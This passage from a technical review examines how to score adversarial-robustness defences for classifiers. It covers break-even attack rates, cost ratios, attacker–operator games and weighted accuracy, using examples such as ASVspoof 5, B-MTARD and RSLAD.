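Researchers who test voice recognition against fake speech publish the attack rate and the costs separately. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge in which systems in one track must distinguish genuine recordings from synthetic or converted ones. The organisers assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. The error rate for fakes therefore has a weight of (0.05 × 10)/(0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or 34.5%. A reader who saw only that weight might conclude that the organisers expected about a third of recordings to be fake.

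Neither number comes from the test data. About 80% of the recordings in that track's evaluation set are fake (542,086 of 680,774), but the organisers compute the two error rates separately and combine them using the 5%. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends this approach because the evaluator doesn't have to discard or duplicate test data to match the expected attack rate.

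The 5% and the ten-to-one ratio have become conventions. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) and *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) both use them. Shared values make results comparable, but a bank should substitute its own. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank where 99% of requests come from account holders. Rejected customers may then cost the bank more in total than accepted fraudsters, even though each fraud costs more. At equal error rates, fraud would be the larger expense only if one fraud cost more than 99 rejections.

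Changing the assumed attack rate can reverse a ranking even when the error costs stay the same. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, scored several systems that must reject both fake speech and ordinary impostors, who make no effort to sound like the customer. With a ten-to-one cost ratio and 5% fakes, a system that was better at rejecting fakes had a lower scaled cost than one that was better at telling speakers apart, at 0.0222 against 0.0268. With 1% fakes and the same ratio, the first system had the higher cost, at 0.0578 against 0.0417.

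Some researchers fold the costs into the probabilities. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) replaces the assumed rates with "effective priors", which allow every error to count as 1. The weight w is an effective prior, so the methods for finding break-even rates and comparing many models work unchanged with w in place of π. The name can be confusing because an effective prior of 16.7% does not mean that 16.7% of inputs are expected to be attacks.

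### Costs that differ within each group

L_a and L_b are averages, and errors within each group can differ greatly in cost. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives each combination of true class and wrong answer its own cost, because classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) sets the cost to zero for errors that attackers have no significant incentive to cause.

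A single L_a is enough only if both models make the same mix of errors. Suppose attackers alter 100 road signs. Model A gets 50 right and makes 20 dangerous errors and 30 trivial ones. Model B gets 45 right and makes 8 dangerous errors and 47 trivial ones. If a dangerous error has a weight of 100 and a trivial one has a weight of 1, Model A's errors total 2,030 and Model B's total 847, so Model B is much safer despite its lower robust accuracy.

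These counts depend on whether the attack was targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it tends to find the easiest error, which may be trivial. Counting only the dangerous errors it happens to find would understate how many an attacker could cause by aiming for them. The evaluator should first run targeted attacks towards each dangerous answer, then look for trivial errors on the remaining inputs. If trivial errors have zero weight, the second step is unnecessary, and measuring r with an untargeted attack would make the model look less safe than it is.

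Errors on clean inputs should also be weighted by the harm they do. If most of the errors a defence adds are confusions between cats and dogs, it may do little harm in a system that looks for vehicles. Shim and colleagues note that accepting an accidental impostor may do less harm than accepting a fraudster, although they weight both errors equally in their experiments.

With unequal costs, it is simplest to compare money directly. Let A be the amount that the defence saves per attacked input, B the amount that its extra errors cost per benign input, and k its extra running cost per input. The defence pays for itself when

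πA > (1 − π)B + k

In the dollar example, B-MTARD saves 3.1 cents per input before running costs, so it would not be worthwhile if it cost 4 cents more per input to run. A one-off cost has to be spread over the inputs the model will handle before it is replaced. An extra $100,000 for training would take about 3.2 million inputs to recover.

### The argument against building robust models

Raff and colleagues used a similar calculation to argue that most companies should not build robust models. Their example with a 1% attack rate assumed equal costs, but their general model does not. Let A now be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, the two expected costs are equal when

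z = wA

(The simplified equation in the paper omits a factor of z.) The largest acceptable loss is therefore the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the cost-adjusted weight. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, that loss is 0.95 points when all errors cost the same, 8.7 points when errors under attack cost ten times as much, and 47.7 points when they cost a hundred times as much. The case against robust models is strong when all errors cost the same, but it disappears at the hundredfold cost.

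B-MTARD gets only 47.44% of attacked images right. If 1% of images are attacked and the cost ratio is ten, that justifies losing at most 4.8 points of clean accuracy. B-MTARD loses 6.4, which would be acceptable only for a defence closer to the ideal.

Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take from 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the extra computation adds D to the cost of each prediction and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if an error costs more than D/(πA − z). With A = 95%, π = 1% and z = 0.5 percentage points, an error must cost more than about 222 times D. If z exceeds πA, no error cost is high enough. Raff and colleagues also state that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite for a given z, because πA − z grows with A.

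One way to judge which attacks matter in practice is to sort them by type and by what the attacker knows. Poisoning alters the training data, inversion extracts that data or copies the model, and evasion, the only type that affects robust accuracy, alters the model's inputs.

| | Black box | Grey box (partial knowledge) | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
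| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, low attack rate | Realistic, medium attack rate | Impractical |

"Solvable" means a readily available remedy, such as adding randomness to the answers to protect private data, works without a robust model. The paper calls white-box attacks impractical because anyone with complete access usually has an easier option. For example, a person who can secretly alter a medical scan could more easily alter the patient's record.

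The grid records the authors' judgement, not measured rates, but it raises a problem for scores based on white-box tests. Raff and colleagues cite grey-box attacks in realistic settings that succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. If a third of attacks succeeded against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it would classify about 63% of attacked images correctly. A version of B-MTARD that stopped every attack would then gain about 25 points of robust accuracy instead of 47. At π = 0.1%, the cost ratio needed to justify the defence would rise from 134 to about 250.

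They also recommend cheaper protections, such as requiring registration, adding hand-written rules and retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. These can lower the attack rate without lowering clean accuracy. If registration halved π from 0.1% to 0.05%, the required cost ratio for B-MTARD would double to about 268. An operator should therefore compare a robust model with the best alternative protection, not just with an unprotected system.

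### Rare but severe attacks

Raff and colleagues accept the opposing argument that a very costly attack can justify a defence even if it almost never happens. In their example, a bank approves a loan in error. An honest customer may repay it, but a criminal may move the money to a country that will not return it, so the two costs could differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend considering robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' software.

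Their cases show why severity alone does not determine whether a system needs robust machine learning. Fraudsters obtained $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass its facial recognition. Fingerprints or cryptographic keys could have prevented much of this loss. (L_a would be the loss per successful deception, which is smaller than the total if the fraudsters deceived the system many times.) In another case, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that it associated with safe programs. Home users could buy the product and study it, so restricting access was not an option, and the paper describes robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies.

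Severe targets also attract persistent attackers. Raising L_a while keeping a single-attempt r would then overstate how much loss the defence prevents.

These cases date from 2023 or earlier, and attack rates measured since then allow a better test of the argument. For hidden text in resumes, which has an attack rate of 1.2%, a defence with the same trade-off as B-MTARD would need a cost ratio of about 11. For weapons-related queries to Claude, it would need a ratio of about 270, if the 0.05% that the filter flagged were all real attacks. A padded resume that wins an interview may well cost an employer less than wrongly rejecting 11 applicants would. Useful help with a biological weapon could plausibly do more harm than wrongly refusing 270 questions. The case for a defence is therefore stronger for the rarer attack, although the defences for these systems will have their own trade-offs.

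Making image classifiers robust now reduces accuracy less than it did when Raff and colleagues wrote, which weakens their conclusion. But nobody has measured how often real attackers use tiny pixel changes, so the cost ratio needed to justify defending against such changes is still unknown.

### When no loss of clean accuracy is acceptable

The warning of Carlini and colleagues that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable covers attacks that are both very unlikely and not very costly. Rearranging the break-even formula shows why both conditions matter:

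largest acceptable Δc = [π/(1 − π)] × (L_a/L_b) × Δr

With one attack per 10,000 inputs, equal costs and B-MTARD's gain of 47.44 points, the largest acceptable loss in clean accuracy is 0.005 points. That is half an image in a test set of 10,000, so any loss the evaluator could detect would be too large. With the same attack rate and a cost ratio of 1,000, a loss of up to 4.7 points would be acceptable. An operator therefore cannot rule out a defence just because attacks are rare.

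### Reporting a result when costs are disputed

People often disagree about how many times worse one error is than another, particularly when one causes inconvenience and the other causes injury. The evaluator can avoid choosing this ratio by reporting the value at which the decision changes. The table gives that value for three choices between CIFAR-10 models. The "2026 leader" is the model ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and the alternative to it is a hypothetical undefended network with 97% clean accuracy and no robustness.

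| Attack rate | B-MTARD over undefended | 2026 leader over undefended | RSLAD over B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,343 | 450 | 11,891 |
| 0.1% | 134 | 45 | 1,188 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 4.5 | 118 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 23 |

A useful report would state, "At an attack rate of 0.1%, B-MTARD does less total harm if one successful attack does more harm than 134 ordinary errors." Two people who estimate that ratio at 20 and 100 can then agree to leave the network undefended. If they estimate it at 50 and 500, their disagreement affects the choice, and better evidence on the harms would be worth collecting. The report should also give c and r for both models, so readers can repeat the calculation with their own attack rate.

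When experts disagree about the cost ratio, the operator should average their costs and then compute the weight, rather than average their weights. Suppose that π is 0.1%, that everyone agrees on L_b, and that two equally credible experts put the cost ratio at 10 and at 280. Their weights are 1.0% and 21.9%, which average 11.4%, just below the 11.8% at which B-MTARD becomes the better choice. But the average cost ratio is 145, above the threshold of 134, so B-MTARD has the lower expected cost. The two averages lead to different choices because each weight is computed by dividing by a different maximum cost, which reduces the influence of the higher estimate. Drummond and Holte suggest averaging scaled costs over a probability distribution for the weight, which has the same drawback if the operator wants to minimise expected losses in money.

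## When attackers respond to the defence

The calculations so far use the same attack rate for every model, which is reasonable if attackers don't know or care which model they face. But some attack only when they expect to profit, so a more robust model may face fewer attacks.

### The attacker's payoff and the operator's

Samsinger and colleagues treat the choice of model as a game. Attackers can reach at most a share r_max of the inputs (r_max is a share of traffic, not an accuracy). If they attack with probability p, the attack rate is π = p · r_max. The operator chooses between an undefended model 1 and a robust model 2. Both sides choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice.

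Let a be the attack success rate, which is 1 − r. Each attack costs O to carry out, a success earns R₊, and a failure costs a further R₋, for example through a banned account or a fine. The expected payoff of one attack is

R₊a − R₋(1 − a) − O

This is positive when a exceeds the threshold

a* = (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

If an attack costs $2, a success earns $10 and a failure costs $6, then a* = 8/16, or 50%. The attacker's best response is to attack every reachable input when a is above a* and none when a is below it. At exactly a*, any p is equally good for the attacker.

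The operator gains G from a right answer, loses L from a wrong one and pays a running cost for each input. The payoff per input is therefore

(G + L)S − L − running cost

with S computed at π = p · r_max. If the two models cost the same to run, the operator's best response is model 1 when p · r_max is below the break-even rate π* and model 2 when it is above. Unequal running costs change π* as before.

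Both sides also have set-up costs, but Samsinger and colleagues assume that these don't depend on either side's choice, so they cancel out. An attacker who hasn't yet paid them would include them when deciding whether to attack. At a 52.56% success rate, the attacker in the dollar example earns about 41 cents per attack and would need about 2,440 attacks to recover $1,000 in set-up costs.

### Where the game settles

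In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The best responses give four cases, if the robust model has lower clean accuracy and both models cost the same to run:

| Attacks pay against | Share attackers can reach | Operator's choice | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Any | Undefended | Never attack |
| The undefended model, and perhaps the robust one | Below π* | Undefended | Attack every reachable input |
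| Both models | Above π* | Robust | Attack every reachable input |
| Only the undefended model | Above π* | Random | Random |

The last case has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If the operator uses the robust model, attackers stop. Without attacks, the undefended model is better, so the operator switches to it. Attackers then return and the operator needs the robust model again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

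- The operator uses the undefended model with probability (a* − a₂)/(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the attack success rates against the undefended and robust models.
- The attacker attacks with probability π*/r_max, which makes the overall attack rate exactly π*.

Attacks succeed 100% of the time against the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 52.56% of the time against B-MTARD, and π* for this pair is 11.8%. If r_max is 20% and a* is 60%, the operator uses the undefended network for 15.7% of inputs, the attacker attacks 59% of the time, and S is 83.4%.

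Heavier penalties would not reduce attacks in this equilibrium. If they raised a* to 80%, the operator would use the undefended network for 57.8% of inputs, so attacking would remain just worthwhile. The attack rate would stay at 11.8% and S at 83.4%. But Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real opponents would reach or stay in such an equilibrium, because a small change in either side's probabilities gives the other a reason to stop randomising.

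They expect a* to be close to zero in practice, since the law rarely punishes such attacks and the rewards are much larger than the costs. Attackers would then attack every input they can reach, so the game reduces to the ordinary score with π = r_max, and the operator's main task is to estimate that share.

### When the operator commits first

An operator usually deploys a model and leaves it in place, so attackers can study it before deciding whether to attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The operator should therefore score each model at the attack rate that model would provoke.

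With a* = 50% and r_max = 20%, attacks on B-MTARD pay because they succeed 52.56% of the time, but attacks on RSLAD, at 49.02%, do not:

| | S if π is fixed at 20% | Attack rate provoked | S after attackers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-MTARD | 80.05% | 20% | 80.05% |
| RSLAD | 77.39% | 0% | 83.99% |

At a fixed attack rate, B-MTARD scores 2.66 points higher than RSLAD. Once attackers respond to the defence, RSLAD scores 3.94 points higher, because nobody attacks it and its score is its clean accuracy. Attackers would target every input they could reach on the undefended network, which would score 75.66%.

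This result depends on the operator's commitment. If both sides chose at the same time, RSLAD would not be an equilibrium choice. The break-even rate between the two networks is 54.3%, far above r_max, so B-MTARD scores higher whether or not attackers act. Attackers would therefore expect the operator to use B-MTARD, and would attack. The same problem arises if the operator promises to use RSLAD but can secretly switch to B-MTARD, since switching would raise the score for as long as attackers believed the promise.

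Committing to a random mixture can be better still. If the operator sends 27% of inputs to B-MTARD and the rest to RSLAD, attacks succeed at most 49.98% of the time, which is just too low to make attacking worthwhile. Clean accuracy, and so S, rises to 85.1%. This assumes that an attacker cannot tell which network will answer and incurs the full cost of every attempt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies a different game, in which the operator chooses a rule for detecting attacks and the attacker imitates normal behaviour, and also finds that the defender must randomise.

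### Revealing whether a model has a defence

Commitment can also hurt the operator. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who cannot see or query the target model. These attackers alter an image to fool a surrogate model of their own and then submit it to the target once. The study covers nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the error rates that one attack, VNI-FGSM, caused on ImageNet:

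| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.41% of images. An operator who secretly uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time can reduce the error rate to 36.07%. Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the choice made the operator worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

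Most of these losses are small, and they arise because Fenaux and colleagues allow the operator to commit only to a single type of model. The operator could publish the 21.53% without revealing which model handles each image, and the attacker would still cause an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate. In their game, attackers always attack and the operator loses exactly what the attackers gain, so openness cannot deter anyone. The RSLAD example differs because the operator benefits when attackers give up.

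The table also shows that attackers can change r as well as π. The defended ImageNet models have 4.12 points less clean accuracy on average. A defence would break even at an attack rate of 12.8% if attackers always used an undefended surrogate, but at 15.9% if they matched their surrogate to the target. Testing with only undefended surrogates therefore makes defences look more worthwhile than they are.

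### How easily the threshold fails

RSLAD scores higher than B-MTARD only when a* is between 49.02% and 52.56%. Below that range, attackers attack both networks, and B-MTARD scores higher. Above it, they attack neither, and B-MTARD scores higher because its clean accuracy is higher. In the dollar example, RSLAD has the advantage only if an attack costs between $1.84 and $2.41. If the cost fell from $2 to $1.80, attackers would return and RSLAD's score would drop from 83.99% to 77.39%.

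The measurement is not precise enough to rely on such a narrow range. On 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for RSLAD's attack success rate is about ±0.98 points, the same as its distance from the threshold. A stronger attack could also raise the success rate. One extra point of attack success would lower S by nearly seven points here, compared with 0.2 points at a fixed attack rate of 20%.

Real attackers probably don't all switch at the same point. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) describes "quantal-response" attackers, who choose better-paying actions more often but not always. For a choice between attacking and staying away, the usual logit form is

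p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × expected payoff))

where a larger λ means that attackers respond more sharply to profit. In the dollar example, with payoffs in dollars, the results are:

| | Attack probability, λ = 1 | S, λ = 1 | Attack probability, λ = 5 | S, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-MTARD | 60% | 83.3% | 89% | 81.0% |
| RSLAD | 46% | 80.9% | 31% | 81.9% |

With λ = 1, the two networks face similar attack rates and B-MTARD still scores higher. RSLAD scores higher only if attackers respond sharply to differences of less than a dollar.

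Recent estimates of attack costs suggest that a* is often far below 50%. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which covers attacks on language models that trade shares, puts the cost of writing a false news item with a language model at less than one cent. If a success were worth $10 and failures cost nothing, a* would be at most 0.1%. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues derive the same threshold for attacks without a penalty in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026). They find that attacking stops being profitable when the defence blocks more than 1 − O/R₊ of attempts, which is 99.9% in this example. The CIFAR-10 model that led RobustBench in April 2026 blocks about 74% of attempts.

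*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers who try many victims and care only about their total profit can make money even if few attempts succeed, as long as each attempt is cheap enough.

Raising a* to 50% in the one-cent example would require an expected penalty of $9.98 per failure. If only one failure in a hundred led to a penalty, that penalty would have to be about $1,000. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that defenders could also make attacks more expensive or successful attacks less valuable.

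An operator rarely knows any of these amounts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) names the attacker's aims, costs and capabilities as the most important unknowns in its model, and tries several types of attacker as a stress test instead of estimating one. It assumes that the attacker can read the defender's design, which it considers conservative. That assumption is cautious for choosing which attacks to test, but a defence deters attackers only if they know about it and believe it works. An attacker who has never heard of RSLAD may attack anyway, and the money the attacker loses doesn't help the operator.

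According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), early work in economics questioned the value of committing to a single action when the other side observes it imperfectly, but later work found that a leader who commits to a random mixture of actions keeps the advantage of committing.

### Deterrence by degrees

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the attacker choose how much effort to spend, so attacks need not switch on and off. The attacker searches for a flaw while the operator tries to find and fix it first. If the attacker wins the race, the profit lasts until the operator repairs the damage. Let m be the rate at which the operator finds flaws and u the rate at which it repairs a break-in. The attacker gives up entirely when

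m · u ≥ θ

where θ is the attacker's profit per unit of time, multiplied by the rate of finding flaws per unit of effort and divided by the cost of that effort. Below θ, the probability of a break-in is 1 − √(m·u/θ). It is 50% when m·u is a quarter of θ, and 10% when m·u is 81% of θ.

The attacker's effort can rise before it falls as the defence improves. With a fixed repair rate, it rises until m·u reaches a quarter of θ, then declines. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds the same pattern and compares it to an arms race. It calls the spending at which the attacker gives up the "price of deterrence". An operator who strengthens a weak defence may therefore see attackers try harder at first, even while they succeed less often.

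That price may exceed the loss it prevents. If a break-in would cost an operator $80,000 and its discovery rate is a quarter of what deterrence requires, its expected loss is $40,000. If each increase equal to the current rate costs $15,000, the three needed for full deterrence cost $45,000. The cheapest policy under the model is to spend about $11,700, which lowers the probability of a break-in to one third and brings the total expected cost to about $38,300. Full deterrence is the best policy only if each increase costs $10,000 or less.

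This model's formulas do not apply directly to c and r, because the model concerns flaws that the operator can repair one by one, whereas an image classifier fails on a large share of possible inputs. But the model shows why an operator should compare the cost of deterrence with the loss from the attacks that would remain under a cheaper defence.

### When only a ceiling on the attack rate is known

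An operator who cannot predict attackers' behaviour may still know the largest share of inputs that attackers could control. If 80% of a system's pictures come from the company's own cameras and 20% from public uploads, and attackers cannot tamper with the cameras, they could control at most 20% of the pictures.

When r is at most c, S = c − π(c − r) never rises as π rises. Its lowest value over all permitted attack rates is therefore its value at the ceiling:

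guaranteed score = (1 − r_max)c + r_max · r

This holds whether attackers are rational, careless or malicious, as long as r is the accuracy under the worst attack in the threat model. With a ceiling of 20%, the guaranteed scores are 75.66% for the undefended network, 80.05% for B-MTARD and 77.39% for RSLAD. If r exceeds c, which can happen when refusals count as correct only under attack, the guaranteed score is c, because the score is lowest at π = 0.

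Choosing the highest guaranteed score is more cautious than using the minimax regret rule. If π can be anything from 0 to 20%, the undefended network has the smallest maximum regret, while B-MTARD has the highest guaranteed score. The guaranteed score also leaves out deterrence, so RSLAD's score doesn't reflect any attacks that its robustness might prevent.

The ceiling on the attack rate must allow for attackers who send more inputs. If a system receives 800 benign pictures and 200 attacked ones, the attack rate is 20%. If attackers triple their uploads, the rate rises to 600/1,400, or 43%. A limit on public uploads would justify a ceiling of 20%, but a historical average would not.

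### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians have used a similar mixture since 1964, when Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, studied how to estimate the centre of a distribution when some of the data are bad. His model is

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

Huber assumed that a known share ε of observations is contaminated and follows an unknown distribution H, while the rest follow the normal distribution Φ. He looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over H. His estimator treats small deviations as the mean does and large ones as the median does, with ε determining where the treatment changes. It is the mean at ε = 0 and the median at ε = 1. Similarly, the choice of classifier moves from the most accurate model towards the most robust one as π grows.

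In the score, π corresponds to ε, the benign inputs to Φ, and the attacked inputs to H. But Huber leaves H almost unrestricted, while r is normally measured on randomly chosen test images with only small changes allowed. If attackers could send anything, they would send only inputs that the model gets wrong. If every model has such inputs, r would be zero and the guaranteed score would be (1 − π)c, so the model with the highest clean accuracy would always have the highest guaranteed score.

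*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that Huber's adversary can add bad data but cannot take good data away. It describes stronger adversaries who can do both. An attacker who sees the incoming pictures and chooses which to alter is in that position, and would alter only pictures that the model gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change. If those make up at least a share π of all pictures, accuracy falls from c to c − π. The table shows what each kind of attacker could do with 20% of the inputs:

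| Attackers can | Undefended | B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|
| Make small changes to random pictures | 75.66% | 80.05% |
| Send anything they like | 75.66% | 70.56% |
| Make small changes to pictures they choose | 74.57% | 68.20% |

B-MTARD is better only in the first row. When attackers choose which pictures to alter, it beats the undefended network only if π exceeds 47.1%, compared with 11.8% when the pictures are random. B-MTARD classifies 40.76% of all pictures correctly when they are clean but wrongly when they are attacked. Attackers who choose these pictures succeed every time until none are left, so B-MTARD would not deter them either. A ceiling on π therefore gives a guarantee only for the kind of attacker that the measured r represents.

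### Defences that change with the traffic

S is a straight line in π only if c and r stay constant as π changes. They may not if the defence uses earlier inputs to decide how to treat the next one. The score is then

S(π) = (1 − π)c(π) + πr(π)

which can curve.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) built a defence against attackers who query a classifier repeatedly and adjust an image after each answer. The defence keeps a list of queries it has flagged as suspicious and compares each new query with the latest one on the list. If the two are similar enough, it misleads the attacker by returning the second most likely class. Reinforcement learning sets the similarity threshold.

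Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained the defence on traffic in which each query came from an attack with probability 0.5, then removed the attacks without retraining it. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.39 to 1.11 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the change in the attack rate and note that an operator could retrain the defence for the new rate.

In the comparison with the largest drop, the defended classifier's clean accuracy was 91.59% when half the queries were attacks and 90.48% when none were. Without the defence, it was 91.69%. The defence therefore appears to lower clean accuracy by 0.10 points in the first case, but lowers it by 1.21 points in the second. If the defence raised robust accuracy by 50 points, the break-even attack rate would be 0.2% using the first figure and 2.4% using the second. The second rate is closer to the truth because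 almost all traffic is benign at such low attack rates.

If c changed steadily between the two tested rates and r stayed constant, S at π = 25% would be only 0.14 points above a straight line between its values at 0 and 50%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested only those two rates, so the true shape between them is unknown. Measuring c at one attack rate and using it at another is a larger mistake than treating the curve as a straight line. An evaluator of such a defence should measure c and r on mixed traffic at several attack rates, including zero and the rate the operator expects.

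Retraining the defence for each attack rate would also bend the line. Each trained version that doesn't react to traffic has its own straight line, and the operator would use whichever version scores highest at the current attack rate. S would then follow the upper edge of all the lines, which falls steeply at first and more gently later.

The value of r also depends on which side adapted last. Against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack called BAGS had these success rates in 100 trials of up to 5,000 queries each:

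| Last change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Operator adds a defence with a fixed threshold | 0% |
| Attacker tunes the attack against it | 93% |
| Operator trains an adaptive defence against the original attack | 0% |
| Attacker trains a new attack against that defence | 30% |
| Operator retrains the defence against the new attack | 0% |

An evaluator who stopped after the operator's first move would report a robust accuracy of 100%, but the attacker's next move reduced it to 7%. If the operator will leave the defence unchanged after deployment, r should come from a test in which the attacker moves last.

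## Equal weights and harmonic means in published results

Researchers who publish a combined score rarely know who will deploy their model, so they can't weight the score by the attack rate or by how serious each kind of error would be. They commonly use equal weights or the harmonic mean instead. The harmonic mean favours models whose clean and robust accuracies are close together, so the two methods can rank different models first.

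### Traffic signs and logical rules

Gürel and colleagues, who coined the term "weighted robust accuracy", used it to evaluate a system on 12 types of German traffic sign, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. The system combines an ordinary neural network, the main model, with 18 helper models that detect simpler features, such as an octagonal border, an arrow or the digits "50". Two kinds of logical rule connect these features to the signs. Permissive rules infer a sign from a feature (an octagon means a stop sign), and preventative rules exclude a sign whose feature is missing (a stop sign must be octagonal). The system learns a weight for each model from training data and picks the most probable sign. Stickers that fool the main model usually leave a stop sign's octagonal border visible, so the helpers can outweigh the main model's mistake.

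White-box attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 reduced the main model's accuracy from 99.38% to 43.13%. With the rules, clean accuracy was 98.28% and robust accuracy was 71.76%, which gives a break-even attack rate of 3.7%. When the main model was a network adversarially trained at 8/255, the rules raised clean accuracy from 93.72% to 96.79% and robust accuracy from 71.76% to 81.58%, so they help at every attack rate.

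These robust accuracies are probably too high. Parts of the system have no gradients, so Gürel and colleagues aimed their white-box attacks at the main model alone. They also attacked a network trained to imitate the whole system, but this was less effective, and the system still classified 76.18% of images correctly. An attacker who also tried to hide the octagon might do much better.

### A prior that the score ignores

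The main model is almost perfect on clean training images, so a system trained only on those would learn to ignore the helpers. Gürel and colleagues therefore added artificial attacked samples, made by randomly flipping the main model's output. They call the share of these samples β and describe it as a prior belief about the balance between benign and adversarial inputs.

Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values of β from 0 to 1 and reported the best results, which used a β of 0.4 for physical attacks, 0.8 for white-box pixel attacks, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and natural corruptions such as low contrast. These values are tuned settings, not estimates of how often each attack occurs, and an operator who cannot tell which attack is coming has to choose one of them. Gürel and colleagues also fixed β at 0.5 for all 46 of their attacks and corruptions and still found consistent improvements.

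The clean accuracies reported for β = 0.8 and β = 0.2 are identical to two decimal places for six of the seven main models and differ by at most 0.04 points for the seventh. Either β made almost no difference on benign images, or most of the clean figures come from one setting. In the second case, a score that combines the clean and robust accuracies would describe a system that nobody tested.

For the physical attacks, Gürel and colleagues digitally added stickers from an earlier study to images of stop signs. The table shows some of their results, and its last column uses β = 0.4 as the attack rate.

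| Model | c | r | Published score (equal weights) | S at π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 5% | 52.5% | 62.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 100% | 12.5% | 56.25% | 65.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 97.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 16/255 | 87.5% | 50% | 68.75% | 72.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 32/255 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary network with rules | 100% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 95.0% |

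With equal weights, the 16/255 network scores higher than the 8/255 network. The two score the same at an attack rate of π = 0.444, so the 8/255 network scores higher at π = 0.4. Equal weights also make the rules look more valuable, which raise the ordinary network's score by 41.25 points in the published column but by 33 points at π = 0.4.

Training and scoring can reasonably use different weights, because random flips only roughly imitate an attack and the β that gives the best score at some attack rate may differ from that rate. But readers who are told that the prior belief is 0.4 will expect the score to use that value.

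The order of the two networks means little because the test used only 40 stop signs, so each image is worth 2.5 points. The 8/255 network was right on 39 clean images and 15 attacked ones, and the 16/255 network on 35 and 20. Equal weights therefore put the 16/255 network ahead by one correct answer, 55 to 54. The benefit of the rules is much better supported, since they raised the ordinary network from 2 correct answers under attack to 35. One version of the system was right on all 40 attacked signs, but with so few signs its true error rate could still be about 7%.

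Equal weights also enter one of the proofs. In a simplified case, the main model is always right on benign inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n helpers of each kind. The helpers make independent errors and are equally reliable under attack. If g is a helper's rate of correct signals minus its rate of false ones, then

S ≥ 1 − exp(−2ng²)

Gürel and colleagues compare the system with a main model that scores 50%, which assumes π = 0.5. In general the main model scores 1 − π, so the bound shows an improvement only when exp(−2ng²) is below π. With g = 0.5, this takes two helpers of each kind at π = 0.5 and ten at π = 0.01. The bound does not count the main model's contribution, so fewer might be enough in practice.

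### An undefended model that ties with a defended one

Zhao and colleagues also give both accuracies a weight of 0.5, because they consider them equally important. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an undefended network then scores almost the same as one trained with TRADES. The undefended network gets 65.03% of clean images right and none under AutoAttack, so it scores 32.52%. The same network trained with TRADES gets 48.45% right on clean images and 16.66% under AutoAttack, so it scores 32.56%. If the test used the usual 10,000 images, each counted once clean and once attacked, the two differ by eight correct answers out of 20,000.

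Fair-ARD has a robust accuracy of 17.51% but scores 32.08%, below the network with no robustness. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, the undefended version scores higher than three of the nine defences.

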